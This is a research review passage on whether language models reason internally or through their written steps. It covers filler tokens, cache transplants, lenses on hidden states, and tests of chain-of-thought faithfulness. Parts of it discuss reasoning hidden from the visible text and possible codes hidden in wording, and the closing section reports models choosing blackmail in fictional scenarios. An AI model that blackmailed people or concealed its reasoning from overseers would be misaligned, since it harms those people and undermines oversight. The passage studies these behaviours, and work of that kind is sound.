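GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, though the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days. The human times are also uncertain, because the team measured some and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate many others. As a check, the team also used the smallest number of reasoning tokens that another model, o3-mini, needed to solve each task. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could solve tasks without writing out its reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens.

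A time horizon indicates how much work a model can do before it needs a relay. It does not measure joint access, because a task may take people a long time without requiring them to combine anything, and some of the tasks only test recall. Ward and colleagues note that horizons for software tasks with written reasoning have doubled about twice as fast, and that most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from reasoning that models write down.

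OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, exceeded the earlier trend, which had pointed to a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because the test is nearly too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute independently estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics.

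Subramani (2026) tested Astra on questions that need a chain of facts. He made up most of them, so they are unlikely to have been in Astra's training data. One group asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the question identifies the city less directly than the last. The table gives the percentage of immediate answers that were correct for Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

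| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra's accuracy fell with each added step, as we would expect if it had to work through the steps. It scored 20% on the longest version, but this is weak evidence because only four of 20 answers were correct, and surnames come in so few lengths that a guess could be right by chance. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

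Astra may not be an ordinary model in the sense used so far. Subramani describes it as a looped transformer and suspects that the loop gives it several chances to look up a fact. Raschka (2026), who writes about how language models work, treats its design as a matter of "architecture rumors". According to Subramani, OpenAI credits Astra's greater intelligence rather than a loop, but he objects that some specific mechanism must produce the extra steps of hidden reasoning. If Astra does have a loop, it still answers without relaying information through text, but its answers show less about what ordinary models can do.

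### A calculation during an unrelated sentence

Immediate answers show that a model combined two contents but not where or how it did so. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. They then examined the hidden states at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". In the lower layers, they could read words such as "arithmetic" and "math". Higher up they read "nine", and higher still "seven", though neither number appears in the copied sentence. In the last few layers the reading changed to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

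To read a hidden state, the researchers found the words that it makes the model more likely to write, at once or later on. A small change to a hidden state in layer ℓ alters the top hidden states at the same position and at later ones, and derivatives describe how large each effect is. The researchers averaged these derivatives over positions in a thousand stretches of ordinary text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t.

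Here h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the top hidden state at position t′. Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ gives its typical effect on the top layer, and the model's final multiplication turns this into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Because of the averaging, the method picks out contents that the model could put into words in many situations, not only the word it is about to write. The researchers call it the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of derivatives. It can identify only things whose name is a single token, and some of its readings make no sense.

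The reading suggests that Sonnet 4.5 squared the 3 and then subtracted 2 while writing text unrelated to either step. Mentioning an expression in the prompt was almost as effective as telling the model to calculate it. The model seems to work out simple arithmetic that it reads, even when it isn't asked to.

A model may not use a number that researchers can read from its hidden state. The copying task also never required Sonnet 4.5 to report the result, so there is no answer to score. The researchers tested whether the model uses such contents by changing them, but they did this with other prompts.

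### Swapping a hidden content

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet 4.5 continued with "8", and "spider" appeared in the readings from its middle layers. The researchers measured how strongly the hidden state pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. The model then answered "6". Across 50 such two-step prompts, the swap changed the top answer to the one that fitted the swapped-in item in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

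Like Shi's intervention on the linking item, this swap should have had no effect on a model that links the question directly to the answer. Swapping the linking items worked best about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answers did, so the model was using the animal before it had reached the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" itself contains a trace of "8" and that the swap changed the answer directly.

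The clearest evidence that a hidden number combines with other contents comes from a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The correct intermediate results are 21 and 42, and the answer is 49. When the researchers replaced the hidden 21 with 63, Sonnet 4.5 answered 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they replaced the hidden 42 with 63, it answered 70, which is 63 + 7. The same number led to different answers because different operations remained. The layers above must have had access to both the new number and the rest of the problem, and the text contained no intermediate results.

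Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect, which suggests that the model did the first addition using contents the lens does not capture. A blank lens reading is therefore weak evidence that a content is absent.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest contents that the lens found at each position, except for words the model was about to write. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, although the model could still classify text and pick out facts from a passage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers conclude that the model does not have to hold the steps internally if it writes them out. If so, a relay and an internal path can do the same job, and a model's use of one does not show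 that it lacked the other.

### The cost of a second task

Making a model copy a sentence is a stricter version of keeping a patient's mouth busy. The bite bar that limited JW's silent speech left him free to move his eyes or a finger. An ordinary language model outputs only tokens, and when it copies a sentence exactly, its words cannot encode anything about the calculation. But copying might have left it with less capacity for other work, as reciting a rhyme would for a person.

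The researchers did not measure how much copying itself interfered with the calculation, but they did add a third task, asking Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while it copied the sentence and calculated. With the calculation alone, the answer appeared among the top five words of the reading at some point in the response on 95% of trials. With citrus fruits added, this fell to 72%. The criterion is generous, because the answer could appear at any of many positions and layers. But chance does not explain the scores, because the answer almost never appeared without an instruction or a mention of the sum.

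The two contents also tended to appear at different words. In one trial, a fruit was readable at "ook" and the answer at "on". At positions where one content was among the top ten words, the other was also among them only 9% of the time, compared with 29% when readings were paired from separate trials. Citrus fruits and farm animals, two topics that needed no calculation, shared positions 46% of the time, close to the 53% predicted by the same kind of comparison.

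Joint access would require the model to be able to use the fruit and the number together. The result suggests that a calculation leaves little room for unrelated content at the same position, but attention might still combine the two at a later position. Nobody asked Sonnet 4.5 a question that needed both. A joint-access test could ask for the fruit whose name has as many letters as the answer to the sum.

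The model seems to have little room for unrelated contents in general. When it read a list of unrelated words, the lens detected only about six of them at any one comma, and one or two within a single layer. The limit may partly reflect what the lens can pick up, but it suggests that success with two contents does not guarantee success with five or six.

### Separate processes and separate positions

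Even after a relay through the wording is ruled out, more than one process may have produced a model's answers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a test in which two processes gave conflicting results. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its hidden states. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The process that continues a text was using information that the swap had not changed, much as a split-brain patient's left hand and speech can give different answers about the same trial.

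A correct sum could also come from several processes. The researchers found that small components involved in two-digit addition divide up the work. One responds when both numbers lie within certain ranges and contributes a rough total. Another responds to two signals, one that the total ends in 5 and one that its last two digits are near 95, and contributes a total ending in 95. Each signal already depends on both numbers, so this division of labour is unlike the two hands that write "7" and "5" side by side, and it does not count against joint access.

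Contents can also travel between positions without becoming text. In the sum about uranium and Euler, a model might find 92 while processing "uranium" and 76 while processing "Euler", and attention could then bring both to the position where the answer begins. The researchers identified a small group of attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, that seem to specialize in moving such contents. When the researchers planted a concept in the hidden states while the model read a user's message, the model later reported it in 54% of trials. Switching off the specialized heads reduced the rate to 9%. Switching off the same number of other heads did not reduce the rate.

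This transfer is internal, not a relay, but it makes the copying result harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 may have worked out "seven" at the token "ook", or worked it out while reading the prompt and fetched it later. "Nine" and then "seven" appear in successive layers at one position, which favours the first explanation, but only an intervention at the earlier positions could rule out the second.

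## Blank text between question and answer

A row of dots between the question and the answer is a good place to look for information that travels between text positions without becoming text. The same dots can follow every question, so any information that reaches the answer through them must travel in the cache.

Sachan reported in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) that filler text rarely improved answers, and Pfau, Merrill and Bowman noted in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it. But Greenblatt found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) that many later models do benefit, with Opus 4.5 rising from 45% to 51% on competition mathematics.

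### How much the dots helped

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what information passes through the blank positions. They used DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, whose weights are public, so researchers can inspect and change their hidden states. Each prompt contained a question, then blank text (dots, a count or the alphabet), then the word "Answer:". The models had to respond immediately.

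Some questions asked for a recalled fact plus a given number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. Others asked for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, or for one letter of a name the model had to recall. The remaining questions needed no outside facts. For example, a prompt might state that bec is 50 and cad is 2bec − 21, add some irrelevant variables, and ask for 2cad − 29. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without filler and with the best filler reported.

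| Task | DeepSeek V3, without / with | Kimi K2, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one fact | 54 / 72 | not reported |
| Add two facts | 21 / 24 | 27 / 36 |
| Give a letter of a recalled name | 61 / 70 | 69 / 75 |
| Solve a system of equations | 31 / 61 | 18 / 36 |

(Kimi K2 had an easier set of equations, so the two models' scores in the last row are not comparable.)

Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score by only three points on adding two facts, the task closest to a joint-access test with two digits. With a count as filler, 135 of 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, so others must have gone from right to wrong for the net gain to be this small.

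Filler placed before the question did not help. Dots there cannot attend to the question, which suggests that the model used the helpful dots to process the question, and that a longer prompt alone was not enough.

A gain in accuracy does not prove this, though. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with a count from 1 to 100 and found mixed results. Opus 4.5 gained about ten points on both arithmetic and multiplication, DeepSeek V3.2 gained only on multiplication, and Qwen3-235B gained on neither. GPT-5.5 already scored above 98% on both, so it had almost no room to improve.

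In a separate multiplication test, with no worked examples in the prompt, some filler did help Qwen3-235B. The gain remained when the researchers stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them. Those positions could not have held information about the question, so the filler must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing how the model spread its attention. To show that a particular content passed through the dots, researchers have to find it there and then change it.

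### From the question to the dots to the answer

Brauer and colleagues began by measuring attention in DeepSeek V3. Most of the attention from the position where the answer begins went to the instructions and worked examples. Without filler, attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, attention to the question in that layer was only 3–4%, while the dots received 13% when there were ten of them and 18% when there were a hundred. The dots in turn attended to the question and to earlier dots, so the answer position drew on the question mostly through the dots instead of directly.

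Attention weights show which positions a model draws information from, but not what that information is. To learn what the dots held, the researchers applied the model's final multiplication to hidden states from earlier layers, as if they came from the last layer. This method, called the logit lens, is simpler than the Jacobian lens, but both showed the same values in the same places in DeepSeek V3.

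When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers correctly after ten dots, the first number was easiest to read at the label "Filler:", just before the dots, where it was the top-ranked number on 79% of trials. The second was easiest to read at one of the dots, where it ranked top on 58% of trials. Both were most readable at about layer 50. The sum appeared at the answer position in layer 59, just below the output, on 88% of trials. The two numbers seem to have been available at different positions and combined only where the answer began.

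On wrong trials, the readings usually still contained both facts but not their sum. Brauer and colleagues pooled the readings from all the filler positions and ranked the numbers they found. In DeepSeek V3, both facts were among the top two numbers on 55% of wrong trials, compared with 34% of correct ones. The sum was among the top two on 2% of wrong trials and 22% of correct ones. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern. The facts probably ranked higher on wrong trials because the sum took one of the top two places less often, so the difference does not mean that the model recalled them better.

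Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them. Since both facts were present, poor recall is unlikely to explain most of the errors. The missing sum is less informative, because a model about to write a wrong total would not be expected to hold the right one near its output. If it had added 74 and 6 and got 81, the reading would also lack 80. The errors could therefore come from a failure to bring the two facts together or from a mistake in adding them, and only the first would be a failure of joint access.

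### Moving the hidden record from one problem to another

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on what the dots held by transplanting cache entries between problems. For example, one problem might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128) and another for the atomic number of tungsten plus 93 (74 + 93 = 167), with the same hundred dots after each question. The researchers ran DeepSeek V3 on both problems in each pair and copied the cache entries at the dots from one run, the donor, into the other, the target. They left the target's text and the rest of its cache unchanged.

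Across 500 pairs, the transplant moved the donor's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the target's possible next tokens. In 13% of cases the donor's answer came first, so the model answered a question that was not in its prompt. That share rose to 22% when the donor had been right and the target wrong. A partial effect is unsurprising, because the answer position could still read the target's own question from the cache.

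For systems of equations, the transplant moved the donor's answer from about 236th place to 15th. It changed the target's answer in 35% of cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6%, so it disrupted the calculation more often than it replaced the result.

The wording cannot have caused these changes, because the text was the same before and after the transplant. They are strong evidence that the cache at the dots carried problem-specific information that the answer depended on.

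The transplants are weaker evidence of where the model did the adding. Both problems in each pair added the same number, so the donor's dots could have supplied either the 35, which the target then added to 93, or the finished sum of 128. Either would make "128" more likely. The swaps in Sonnet 4.5 avoided this problem because replacing a hidden 21 with 63 led to an answer that the model had not calculated anywhere before. A similar test here would put the Mozart dots into a problem that adds 50 to the atomic number of tungsten. An answer of 85 would show that the model had added its own 50 to the transplanted 35, while 128 would show that it had copied a finished sum.

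Results from a more selective transplant favour the account in which separate facts moved. Brauer and colleagues paired problems that shared one atomic number and differed in the other, with 50 dots after each question. Copying all 53 filler positions, which include the label, moved the donor's answer up by 70 places. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable moved it up by 65 places, and copying the other 41 moved it up by 12. For the second number, 16 positions accounted for 49 of the 58 places gained. The effect came mainly from the positions where the lens had found the relevant fact, although some of them might also have held the sum.

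### How much a position can carry

The bits in a text can be counted in the same way as those in LB's signal. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a text of n tokens can take at most Vⁿ forms, so its wording carries at most

n log₂ V bits.

One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. DeepSeek V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, which raises the limit to 17.0 bits. A prescribed row of dots has only one possible form, so its text carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits, however long the row is.

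The cache at the same position is far larger. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3 stores 70,272 bytes for each token. At two bytes per number, that is 35,136 numbers, or 576 for each of its 61 layers. The total is about 562,000 bits, some 33,000 times the limit for the token itself. DeepSeek designed this cache to be compact, and Llama 3.1 405B stores more than seven times as much.

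These figures measure storage. The amount of useful information may be much smaller, because many of the stored numbers may encode overlapping information, and the cache at a dot cannot hold more about the question than the question itself contains. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), pairs of models that exchanged cache entries scored only about 3% to 5% higher than pairs that exchanged text. The cache carried something useful that the text did not, but the advantage was much smaller than the difference in storage.

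The calculation also doesn't show which route a single fact has taken. An atomic number from 1 to 118 needs only log₂ 118 ≈ 6.9 bits, so one written token could carry it. The limit is informative when a model has to pass on several contents at once. Six independent digits need log₂ 10⁶ ≈ 19.9 bits, more than one token can carry. If a model wrote a single free token and then used all six digits reliably, at least some of the information must have reached the later process through the cache. The same reasoning ruled out a one-bit frown as an explanation for naming many pictures.

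### How many steps blank text allows

The cache can hold much more information than a token, but it cannot return a result to a lower layer, as a written word can. Extra dots therefore let the model do more work in parallel without adding any layers.

For example, suppose a prompt gives the links A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F and F→G, and asks which letter is six links from A. Suppose also that the model has four layers and that each layer can follow one link. If s(ℓ) is the largest number of links followed by layer ℓ at any position, then

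s(0) = 0 and s(ℓ) ≤ s(ℓ − 1) + 1,

so s(4) is at most 4. The number of dots does not appear in the formula. The table shows how far the model can get.

| Layer | At the first dot | At the hundredth dot | After the model writes "E" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | F |
| 2 | C | C | G |
| 3 | D | D | |
| 4 | E | E | |

After four layers, the model has reached E at every position. If it writes "E", that letter enters layer 1 at the next position, and the model can reach G in two more layers. With L layers and r written results, this procedure can follow up to (r + 1)L links.

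Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make a similar calculation for real models. A layer performs many elementary operations in sequence, so they count those operations instead of layers. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they find that the longest sequence between one written token and the next is at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

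operations, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text, with dots or anything else, therefore raises the bound by only 20. The small increase comes from attention, which has to sum over more positions.

Extra width can still help with a question that looks sequential. Suppose the four-layer model could devote one dot to each letter from A to G. In three layers, the dot for D would follow three links to G, while the answer position would follow three links from A to D. In layer 4, the answer position could look up the dot for D and read off G. The model would have followed six links with only four layers, by working out the second half of the chain from every possible halfway point. *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning*, a blog post that argues for the limit on depth, acknowledges that some sequential problems can be rearranged like this, though the result is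 less efficient. Here, the model needs a dot for every possible halfway point, which becomes impractical when there are thousands.

A model also has to learn how to divide up the work. Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model to say whether any three items in a list summed to zero. The model learned to do this perfectly with dots but failed without them, because the dots gave it room to work on many pairs at once. To learn to use the dots, it needed examples with the sums of pairs written out in a fixed order. It did not learn this from examples in which each step depended on the previous result.

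Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) also give a general proof of the limit in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. Slightly idealized models with blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰, which a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input, as long as the circuit can grow wider. Running the same layers repeatedly extends the class, but adding more blanks does not. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that the result changes little with the type of attention or the width of the model. The proof concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it does not establish whether 61 layers are enough for a particular question.

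DeepSeek V3's results on the equations fit this account. Without filler, the successive values (such as 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129) appeared at the answer position in order from lower to higher layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues compared these patterns by eye and for only one task, but the patterns suggest that filler spread the same calculation over more positions, while writing it out split it into separate steps. The large gain on these problems therefore need not mean that the dots allowed a longer chain. DeepSeek V3 could already solve 31% of them in a single pass, and the extra positions may have made it easier to keep track of the variables.

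### Relay by wording and transfer by cache

Written reasoning uses both routes at once. When a model writes "Hay" as the name of Russ's spouse and then reads it back, it also creates cache entries at that position. These entries can hold information about Russ or the question that "Hay" does not express. Later positions can use the name, the cache entries or both.

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) came close to separating the two. The researchers trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then deleted the block from the cache but kept the summary's cache entries, which the model had computed while it could still read the block. When the researchers recomputed those entries with the block removed from the text, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell by 15 percentage points. The wording of the summaries was unchanged, so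 the model had been using information that the wording did not contain.

The researchers could also recover details of the deleted blocks from the original cache entries, even when the summaries did not mention those details. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because the models had learned to work with entries computed with the block present, and the recomputed entries were unfamiliar. Still, the experiment shows why a correct answer after written steps does not establish that the words carried the necessary content.

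When a model writes a fixed number of dots, they return to it as input and give the cache places to store information, but their text contains no information about the problem. In most filler experiments, the researchers supply the dots, but Brauer and colleagues also had Kimi K2.5, a later model, write its own. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% when it wrote 25 dots, and to 46% when it wrote a count. The researchers scored only responses that followed the required format. Otherwise, the number of dots could have been a code. A model that wrote 35 dots for Mozart's age would be relaying the age through its output, much as the timing of a signal could give LB a digit.

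Relay by wording resembles a patient's external cue, since others can perceive it and it can carry only as much as its code allows. Transfer by cache is more like an internal connection, such as the centimetre of callosal fibres that BT kept, because it can deliver content without changing outward behaviour. However, callosal fibres connect the hemispheres in both directions, while the cache carries information only to later positions and higher layers.

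## Changing the written steps to see whether the answer follows

A model that writes "Hay" as the name of Russ's spouse and then gives Hay's birthplace may have passed the name to itself through the text, or it may have found the birthplace before it wrote anything and then written steps to fit. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote an intermediate value of 0.8 as if it were a step towards the answer, but an analysis of its internal processing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

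Researchers can't tell these cases apart by reading the steps, because the text could be identical in both. They therefore change the text and see whether the answer changes too. It is as if Gazzaniga had replaced Joe's drawing of a telephone with one of a teapot before Joe could look at it.

### Replacing one name

Suppose a model has written "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in". An experimenter stops it there and changes "Hay" to "Kim", another invented person, who comes from the invented city of Denby. The software recomputes the cache from the edited text, and the model continues.

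If the model answers "Showing", Hay's birthplace, it must have reached the city by an internal path, because the text no longer names Hay. It may already have had the city available, or it may have identified Hay again from the words "Russ's spouse". Either way, it did not need the written name, which is evidence against a relay. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model could normally use the written name and fall back on the internal path only when the name conflicts with what it has learned.

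If the model answers "Denby", it used the written name on that trial, but it may not have needed to. It might have had Showing available and followed the text anyway, as someone with an intact callosum who had seen a telephone would still say "teapot" if asked to name the drawing in front of them. An answer that is neither city shows only that the edit disrupted the model.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

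In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used edits that later studies have built on. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model questions from eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 samples of written reasoning for each question, most three to six sentences long.

In one experiment, researchers cut off each sample of the model's reasoning after every sentence in turn and made the model answer each time. If the answer matched the one it gave after the full reasoning, the missing sentences had not determined it. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One problem required calculating 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. The second model changed 24% to 20%, and the original model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

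The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers made the edit, for four of the tests.

| Test | Reasoning cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44 | 52 | 28 / 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26 | 31 | 42 / 43 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12 | 23 | 71 / 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2 | 7 | 96 / 96 |

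The model almost never needed the steps it wrote on ARC Easy, but on AQuA, removing the reasoning altogether changed more than 60% of the answers. On the logic test, written steps changed many answers without improving them overall, so a changed answer does not by itself show that the text supplied something the model lacked.

Paraphrasing tests a different possibility, that the model hides information in its choice of words. A second model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the new version. Its accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against such a code. But a paraphrase would leave the numbers unchanged, so it would not disturb a code that uses them. Levy and colleagues imagine a process that writes every intermediate number 10 too high and subtracts 10 when reading it back. An experimenter who edited the reasoning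 and took these numbers at face value would predict the wrong answer.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the largest model. On addition problems, the steps mattered less for larger models and easier sums. A model seems to depend less on its written steps when it can find the answer without them.

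### When the answer is settled

*LIFT* (2025) points out that cutting reasoning short avoids the unnatural steps that an inserted mistake can create, because it adds no text. It can also show roughly when a model reaches its answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looked for the earliest step at which a model, if interrupted, would already give its final answer. In five reasoning models, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. This probably overstates how much of the text was unnecessary, since an early match can be a lucky guess that the model later abandons and then returns to.

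The results depend heavily on the kind of question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, interrupted the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from hidden states. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, both methods predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, long before another model could tell the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the predictions started near chance and improved as the text grew. Recall questions do not always follow the MMLU pattern, though. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) made a similar check on a medical model and found no sign that it chose an option first and justified it afterwards.

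Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried to separate answers that a model works out internally from answers that it copies from its own text. They cut reasoning short in 11 languages and calculated

∫₀¹ a(r) [1 − g(r)] dr,

where a(r) is the model's accuracy when it has a fraction r of its reasoning, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers that the visible text already contains. For the largest model, working in English, the score was 0.53 on school mathematics problems and 0.06 on problems from AIME, a much harder competition.

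Liu and colleagues take high scores as a sign that the model has already computed the answer internally, but part of that computation may have gone through the text. If the written steps for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 stop at 42, the model only has to add 7. The text does not contain the answer, 49, but the model may have needed the 42 to reach it. Having the models answer without any written reasoning avoids this problem, and in several languages they then solved only about 20% of the school problems.

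Some answers clearly form late. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models wrote out their count step by step, and a probe tried to read the final answer from their hidden states as they counted. For Qwen3-32B, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 51% when one digit remained and 94% once the model had counted the last one. Without written steps, the models were near chance, which supports this result. On knowledge questions, the probes picked up an early signal, but it was less accurate than the model's own immediate answers.

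Researchers can also change an early decision and see how the written steps change. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to call an external tool. In some cases, a probe could predict the decision before the model wrote any reasoning. Altering the hidden states reversed 7–79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning then often justified the new choice. This shows that something internal shaped the text, but the text may still have affected the decision, because the altered state could have changed the reasoning first.

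### Answers that follow an edit

Answers follow the written steps most clearly in calculations. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small Qwen model to do long multiplication and to find the best path through a grid of numbers. Without written steps, the model failed on larger problems. When the researchers replaced one intermediate number with a random one, the later steps often changed correctly to match the new number. In 8493 × 7, for example, changing a carried digit from 2 to 4 changed the result from 59,451 to 59,471.

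Deleting all the words and leaving only numbers and symbols did little harm, which fits the comparison with variables in a program. But the model did not use every number it wrote. When it multiplied by 1, it often copied the other number and ignored a carried digit that the researchers had changed. Such shortcuts were the most common reason that edits failed. A model can therefore pass information to itself through some written steps while ignoring others.

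A changed answer is easier to interpret when the edit leaves only one correct new answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) used such edits to test 12 models on four tasks. In one task, a model marked a list of statements about a student's chemistry answer as true or false, and the marks determined the grade. In another, it traced the variables in a short program before giving the output. The researchers then changed a mark or a variable. With Qwen3-235B, 83% of the grades agreed with the model's own list, and 70% agreed both before and after the edit. For the programs, the figures were 74% and 16%.

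The prompt contained the program and its input, so the model could calculate the output without the trace. The model was also right to keep the old output, since the edited trace was wrong about the program. The result is therefore good evidence that the model did not need the trace, but it does little to show that the model would ignore a trace it had no reason to doubt.

A model's answer can also follow the text when the model is only copying from it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested models on worked solutions that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". For Qwen 2.5 3B, errors in the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia deleted the answer line and kept the reasoning, similar errors lowered it by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying the final line.

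Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer 63–100% of the time, while one with 32 billion did so about 1% of the time. An experimenter testing whether "Hay" served as a relay therefore has to change the name before "Showing" appears in the text.

The choice of trials can bias the result too. Some studies count only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that this changes the measured rate of following by

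Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where C is 1 if the original answer was correct and A is 1 if the answer changed as it should after the edit. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of each, and half are hard, with a 50% chance of each. If the two outcomes are otherwise independent, the model follows 70% of all edits but about 76% of those on questions it had answered correctly. Pan and Pan found a difference of 7.4 points on arithmetic problems with the model GLM-5.3. They edited the problems and not the model's steps, but the same formula applies to both. They also designed placebo edits, which change the text but should leave the answer the same, and these can reveal answers that change merely because something looks different.

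### Errors that the model corrects

Suppose the model reads "Kim" and continues, "Wait, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing." It gives the old answer, but it may not have reached it internally, because it wrote "Hay" again and could have used the written name to find the birthplace. Correcting the name required only the fact about Russ's marriage.

A model that corrects half of the inserted names will follow at most about half of the edits, even if it always depends on the names it writes itself. A model may also detect that "Kim" is wrong but use it anyway, so answering "Denby" does not show that it lacked Hay's name.

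Some corrections leave no trace in the reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" at the start of a model's reasoning. On school mathematics problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases. They visibly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B did so much more often, in 43% of the school problems and 82% of a harder set.

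The right answers are weaker evidence against a relay than they seem, because these models can write more steps after their reasoning has officially ended and might have solved the problem again there. When Phan and colleagues hid the question and left only the flawed reasoning, some answers were still right. With no question to go back to, the models may have recalculated from other numbers in the reasoning. The text would then have supplied information even though the answer did not follow the error.

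The models almost never recovered in this way from their own errors, and right answers after wrong reasoning made up less than 2% of unedited trials. When an error is inserted into simple addition, the model could have done that step correctly, but its own errors tend to occur where it lacks the ability or knowledge to do better. Recovery from an inserted error is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on the steps it normally writes.

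Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Thought Branches* by using replacements that the model itself might have written. They studied fictional scenarios in which models sometimes chose blackmail. Inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on the choice when they were handwritten or came from other models. The researchers then generated many continuations from the model at the same point and selected one with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Deleted ideas also tended to reappear later in the reasoning, so the researchers regenerated the text until an idea stayed out. A single handwritten edit that fails to change the answer can therefore make the text seem less important than it is.

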